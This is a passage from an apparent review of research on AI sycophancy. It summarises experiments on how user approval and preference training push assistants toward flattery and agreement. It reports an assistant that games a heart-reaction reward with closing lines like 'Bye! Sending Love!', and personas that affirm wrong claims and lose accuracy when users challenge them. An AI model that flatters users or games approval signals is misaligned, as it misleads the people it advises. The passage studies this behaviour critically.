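In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a cleaner experiment from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to an answer. A reward model predicted how likely each answer was to receive a heart, and the researchers added this prediction to their usual scores for helpfulness and safety.

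| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As training put more weight on hearts, the assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell, most of all at the highest weight, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. When the weight was too high, the assistant learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts but didn't help users.

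Users gave hearts to only about one message in 1,000, often at the end of a friendly conversation. A 28% increase would mean roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Yet the training changed the assistant's tone for everyone, including the great majority who never press the heart.

Han and colleagues' experiment shows that training on users' approval can change an assistant's manner and make it somewhat less useful. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, and a bubbly answer can still tell a user that their estimate is wrong. Experiments that vary the answers directly could test whether users approve more of answers that wrongly agree with them.

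### Ratings without a preference behind them

Shapira and colleagues treat each rating as evidence of what people prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that many raters have no settled preference to report. In surveys, people often answer questions they have never thought about, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

To check this, they looked for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of such exchanges (20%), the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person saw a user say "Hello" and the assistant offer to help, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

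Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters making up an opinion on the spot. Most of the others looked like carelessness. Because the researchers selected these ratings for being inconsistent, the proportions do not show how common such ratings are overall.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the more consistent raters saw more harm. The link between consistency and higher harm ratings may partly come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

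The objection changes what a preference for flattery in the data would mean, but the problem remains because random ratings weaken the bias without cancelling it. Suppose half of all ratings are coin tosses and the other half favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Overall, 55% of ratings then favour the agreeing answer, as in the worked example, and strong enough training would still make the model agree in most of its answers.

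Opinions that raters make up on the spot may not be random. A rater with no view on office plants still has to choose a response, and may pick the one that says "you have a real instinct for business" because the praise is pleasant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) have no data yet, but they suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction, in which case collecting more ratings would not average out the effect.

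People who rate answers about their own business plans probably care more about the result than people who rate a greeting, so their ratings may be more stable. A company could check this by showing raters the same two answers again a week later, and could give less weight to ratings from people who change their minds. This would remove some of the noise, but ratings from people who choose the flattering answer every time would keep their full weight.

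## How people rate agreeable and candid assistants

In stored preference data, answers that agree with the user may also be better in other ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025. Most wanted to know whether sycophancy harms users, but the ratings they collected also test some predictions from the older psychology research.

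### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the other, with 801, varied whether people believed an AI or a person had written the reply. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

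People rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they rated the agreeing chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated their trust in its competence 0.43 points higher and their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher, on scales from 0 to 7. Based on the published confidence intervals, the estimated effect size for each of these four differences is about d = 0.3, close to Gordon's average for flattery between people.

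The live comparison probably overstates how much people like agreement. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report telling the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People could dislike eight turns of such criticism without wanting flattery. The comparison included no neutral chatbot, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

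Nobody judged who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some users may have been right to rate the disapproving chatbot lower. The imagined quarrels test candour better, because the forum had blamed the poster in all four. People still gave lower ratings to the reply that agreed with the forum.

None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, including age, gender, personality and use of AI, clearly changed how much an assistant's agreement raised its ratings. Detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more people than detecting an average effect, so the experiments could have missed modest differences. In the experiment that varied tone, however, agreement did more to convince people that they were right in the quarrel if they had a positive attitude towards AI.

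### Candour without condemnation

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared agreement with candid feedback that was milder than condemnation. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told the candid persona to judge claims on their merits, change position only for a good reason and stay respectful. The default persona had no extra instructions. The mildly sycophantic persona could raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic one was never to tell users they were wrong.

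Two hundred people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of these personas. After each discussion, they rated the persona on five-point scales. The table shows how far each persona's ratings exceeded the candid one's, adjusted for factors such as the topic and people's initial opinions. The accuracy figures come from separate tests in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

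| Persona | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect: lead over candid | Satisfaction: lead over candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Before adjustment, the candid persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. People also trusted the candid persona about half a point less than the default one.

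Adding flattery did not measurably raise ratings. The strongly sycophantic persona scored 0.03 points higher than the default for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction, both within the study's margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The default persona was already agreeable, matching users' stated views on 72 to 80% of questions in three standard tests. It also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement.

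Approval may therefore rise steeply as an assistant goes from candid to ordinarily agreeable, then level off as it becomes more flattering. If so, a company relying on ratings like these would have little reason to make its assistant more flattering, but a strong reason not to make it more candid.

The accuracy figures do not show that people marked down correct answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answer and nobody rated the model's answers to the factual ones. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. This task was the closest match to a user asking about their own business plan, but Naveed and Fain did not ask the writers to rate the feedback.

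### Separating tone from agreement

The candid persona also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic ones had to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people disliked the candid persona's disagreement or its manner. A company could train an assistant to disagree kindly and lose little approval if people disliked the manner, but not if they disliked the disagreement itself.

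In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, a friendly style did not clearly raise ratings of quality or willingness to return, and it did not clearly change the effect of agreement on either. But agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was friendly. The estimated difference was 0.57 points, though it could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.14.

Sun found a similar pattern when people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot complimented them, they thought it less authentic if it adapted to their opinions than if it kept presenting both sides (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but when its tone was neutral, they thought it more authentic if it adapted (4.09 against 3.71). One man who had talked to the neutral, adaptive version doubted that its programming was why it agreed with him, writing, "I think I was making good points."

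The difference between the two tones was only just statistically significant (p = .033), but observers' ratings in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* are consistent with it. The more obsequious a chatbot seemed to observers, the less they trusted it, with correlations of −.26 and −.34 in two studies. Trust was almost unrelated to uncritical agreement (−.01 and .02) and positively correlated with excitement (.24 and .25).

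People may suspect a motive behind praise but treat plain agreement as a sign that they are right. The person with the houseplant plan might dismiss "you have a real instinct for business" but believe an assistant that calls their sales estimate realistic without praising them. Removing gushing praise from an assistant could therefore make its remaining sycophancy more persuasive.

### Three weeks with one assistant

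A user might enjoy agreement at first and tire of it later. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with an assistant that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest used no assistant. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so affirmation would often have been undeserved.

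All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, which makes this a better test of agreement than the comparison of personas. But the researchers had a model remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's answers, which may also have removed some warmth.

People felt more understood by the affirming assistant than by the other two, found it more helpful and felt better after using it. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. Other reactions stayed flat or declined slightly, but people still rated the affirming assistant highest. To reduce sycophancy at all, OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would therefore need to measure satisfaction over more than three weeks.

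In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The affirming assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, and the published test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by about 25% and 20%. If people chose between only two assistants at a time and the assistants' relative popularity stayed the same, the affirming one would beat either of the others about 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score it 0.8 to 1 points higher than the others.

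This supports the prediction from research on selective exposure that people will choose an assistant that agrees with them. The preference is about as strong as the one Hart and colleagues found for articles that agree with the reader. However, nearly half of participants preferred an assistant that did not affirm them.

### Feeling understood and getting good advice

People's reasons for choosing an assistant are relevant to the prediction that raters reward praise more when asked about satisfaction than when asked about accuracy. Those who chose the affirming assistant often said it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The two groups were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

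In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral assistant. They rated the affirming one higher for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for understanding and care (d = 0.54). The difference was close to zero for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). A company might therefore collect less biased ratings if it asked raters only about the information in an answer.

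Cheng and colleagues' results fit the prediction less well, because agreement raised trust in the chatbot's competence about as much as it raised willingness to return. None of these experiments included a direct question about an answer's accuracy or randomly assigned people to different questions. The evidence favours the prediction when people instead rate an assistant's usefulness as a source of information, but agreement may raise ratings of trust as much as ratings of satisfaction.

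### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Markant's model implies that people will trust an assistant less if it contradicts something they feel sure of. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Always agreeing with someone is as one-sided as always disagreeing, but participants seem to have noticed the bias mainly when it went against them.

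The experiments also found that people enjoyed the agreeing chatbots because they felt validated, but became more extreme and more certain because the chatbots presented only facts that supported their views. A flattering tone and a selective argument could therefore have different effects in the same answer.

Cheng and colleagues' participants also called the agreeing chatbot "objective" and "fair" in their comments. According to the preprint, participants described the disapproving chatbot in such terms about as often. That similarity fits the credibility explanation less well, but counting remarks is a cruder measure than asking everyone to rate bias.

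A stricter test would check whether people who are more confident in their opinion lower their ratings more when an assistant contradicts them. Naveed and Fain asked participants how confident they were before each discussion and adjusted the results for confidence, but they do not report this comparison. Their existing data are probably enough to make it.

### A warning above the chat

The department store experiments led to the prediction that users who know an assistant flatters them will discount its praise only partly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot had the same instructions as the agreeing one in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Some people saw a banner throughout the conversation that warned,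 "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A stronger version added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

This experiment had no candid chatbot, so its results alone cannot show how much of sycophancy's appeal the warning removed. The table compares the stronger warning's effect with the agreeing chatbot's lead in the earlier experiment, estimated from the published intervals.

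| Measure | Lead of agreeing over disapproving chatbot (d) | Effect of the stronger warning (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Trust in competence | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Trust in integrity | 0.27 | −0.16 |
| Willingness to return | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 0.63 | −0.09 |

By this rough comparison, the warning removed between a third and three fifths of the lead in ratings. Its effect on people's belief that they were in the right was small enough to be due to chance. The prediction therefore held for ratings, at least when the alternative was disapproving. The lead over a neutral chatbot would probably be smaller, so the same warning might remove a larger share of it.

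People who saw the warning banner felt as understood, validated and cared for as people who did not. This resembles Fogg and Nass's finding that praise still pleased students who knew it was random. But the banner said only that the chatbot *may* agree with users who are wrong, so each user could assume that it was right to agree with them.

A simpler banner saying that the chatbot was an AI and not a human had no detectable effect. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment with imagined quarrels, people rated replies lower if they thought an AI had written them, but they still rated agreeing replies higher than disapproving ones. Both results fit the prediction that praise can work even when it doesn't come from a human. Neither shows what people believed about the AI's sincerity, so nobody has tested whether praise raises a chatbot's ratings when users are sure the praise means nothing.

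The participants also gave their ratings soon after the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning's effect fades within days, as the department store research suggests it might.

### The user's own problem and someone else's

If flattery works better on recipients than on observers, users who discuss their own problems should reward sycophancy more than outside raters do.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, with replies that ranged from critical to sycophantic. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most and rated them the most competent. Sycophantic replies scored lower on both measures, though participants rated them as somewhat warmer in quarrels about personal relationships. By contrast, most of the 500 people in Ibrahim and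 colleagues' choice experiment preferred an affirming assistant to a neutral one when the problem was their own.

Research on flattery would predict this contrast, but the two studies asked different questions. A reader can trust a measured reply most and still prefer to talk to a supportive assistant. Yu and Rau's most sycophantic replies also glorified the user, which most affirming assistants may not do.

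Cheng and colleagues' experiments do not support the prediction. Agreement raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points when people imagined someone else's quarrel as their own, but by only 0.46 points when people discussed a real quarrel of their own. However, those imagining a quarrel read a single reply, which is very different from the eight-turn chat the others had, and people who put themselves in the poster's place are not quite outside raters.

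### Predictions that remain untested

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns users who think poorly of themselves. Swann's research implies that, given time to think, they should prefer an assistant that agrees with their self-criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured five broad personality traits but not self-esteem, and Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study measured agreeableness, social ties and trust in AI. These measures don't show whether someone thinks they are bad at business or a bad friend.

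The live chats about quarrels could have tested self-verification theory. Some participants presumably blamed themselves beforehand, and the theory predicts that they would find the disapproving chatbot more accurate, and perhaps prefer it. But Cheng and colleagues asked who was in the right only after the chat, when the chatbot had already influenced the answer. Asking before the chat as well would identify the people who blamed themselves, although some of them would have been at fault and could prefer the disapproving chatbot because it was correct.

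None of the experiments varied how long people had to give a rating, so they also don't show whether quick ratings favour praise more than considered ones do. They also did not test whether users ask softer questions about their weaknesses than about their strengths. The researchers usually chose the topic, and often the kind of problem, so testing that prediction would require prompts that people wrote for their own purposes.

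Testing the prediction that errors go undetected more often in agreeable answers requires raters who check facts. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, and the other experiments were mostly about advice or opinions.

Accountability has not been properly tested either. Cheng and colleagues had participants write down their impression of the reply or chatbot before rating it, and participants still rated the agreeable ones higher. But nobody was going to question them about what they wrote.
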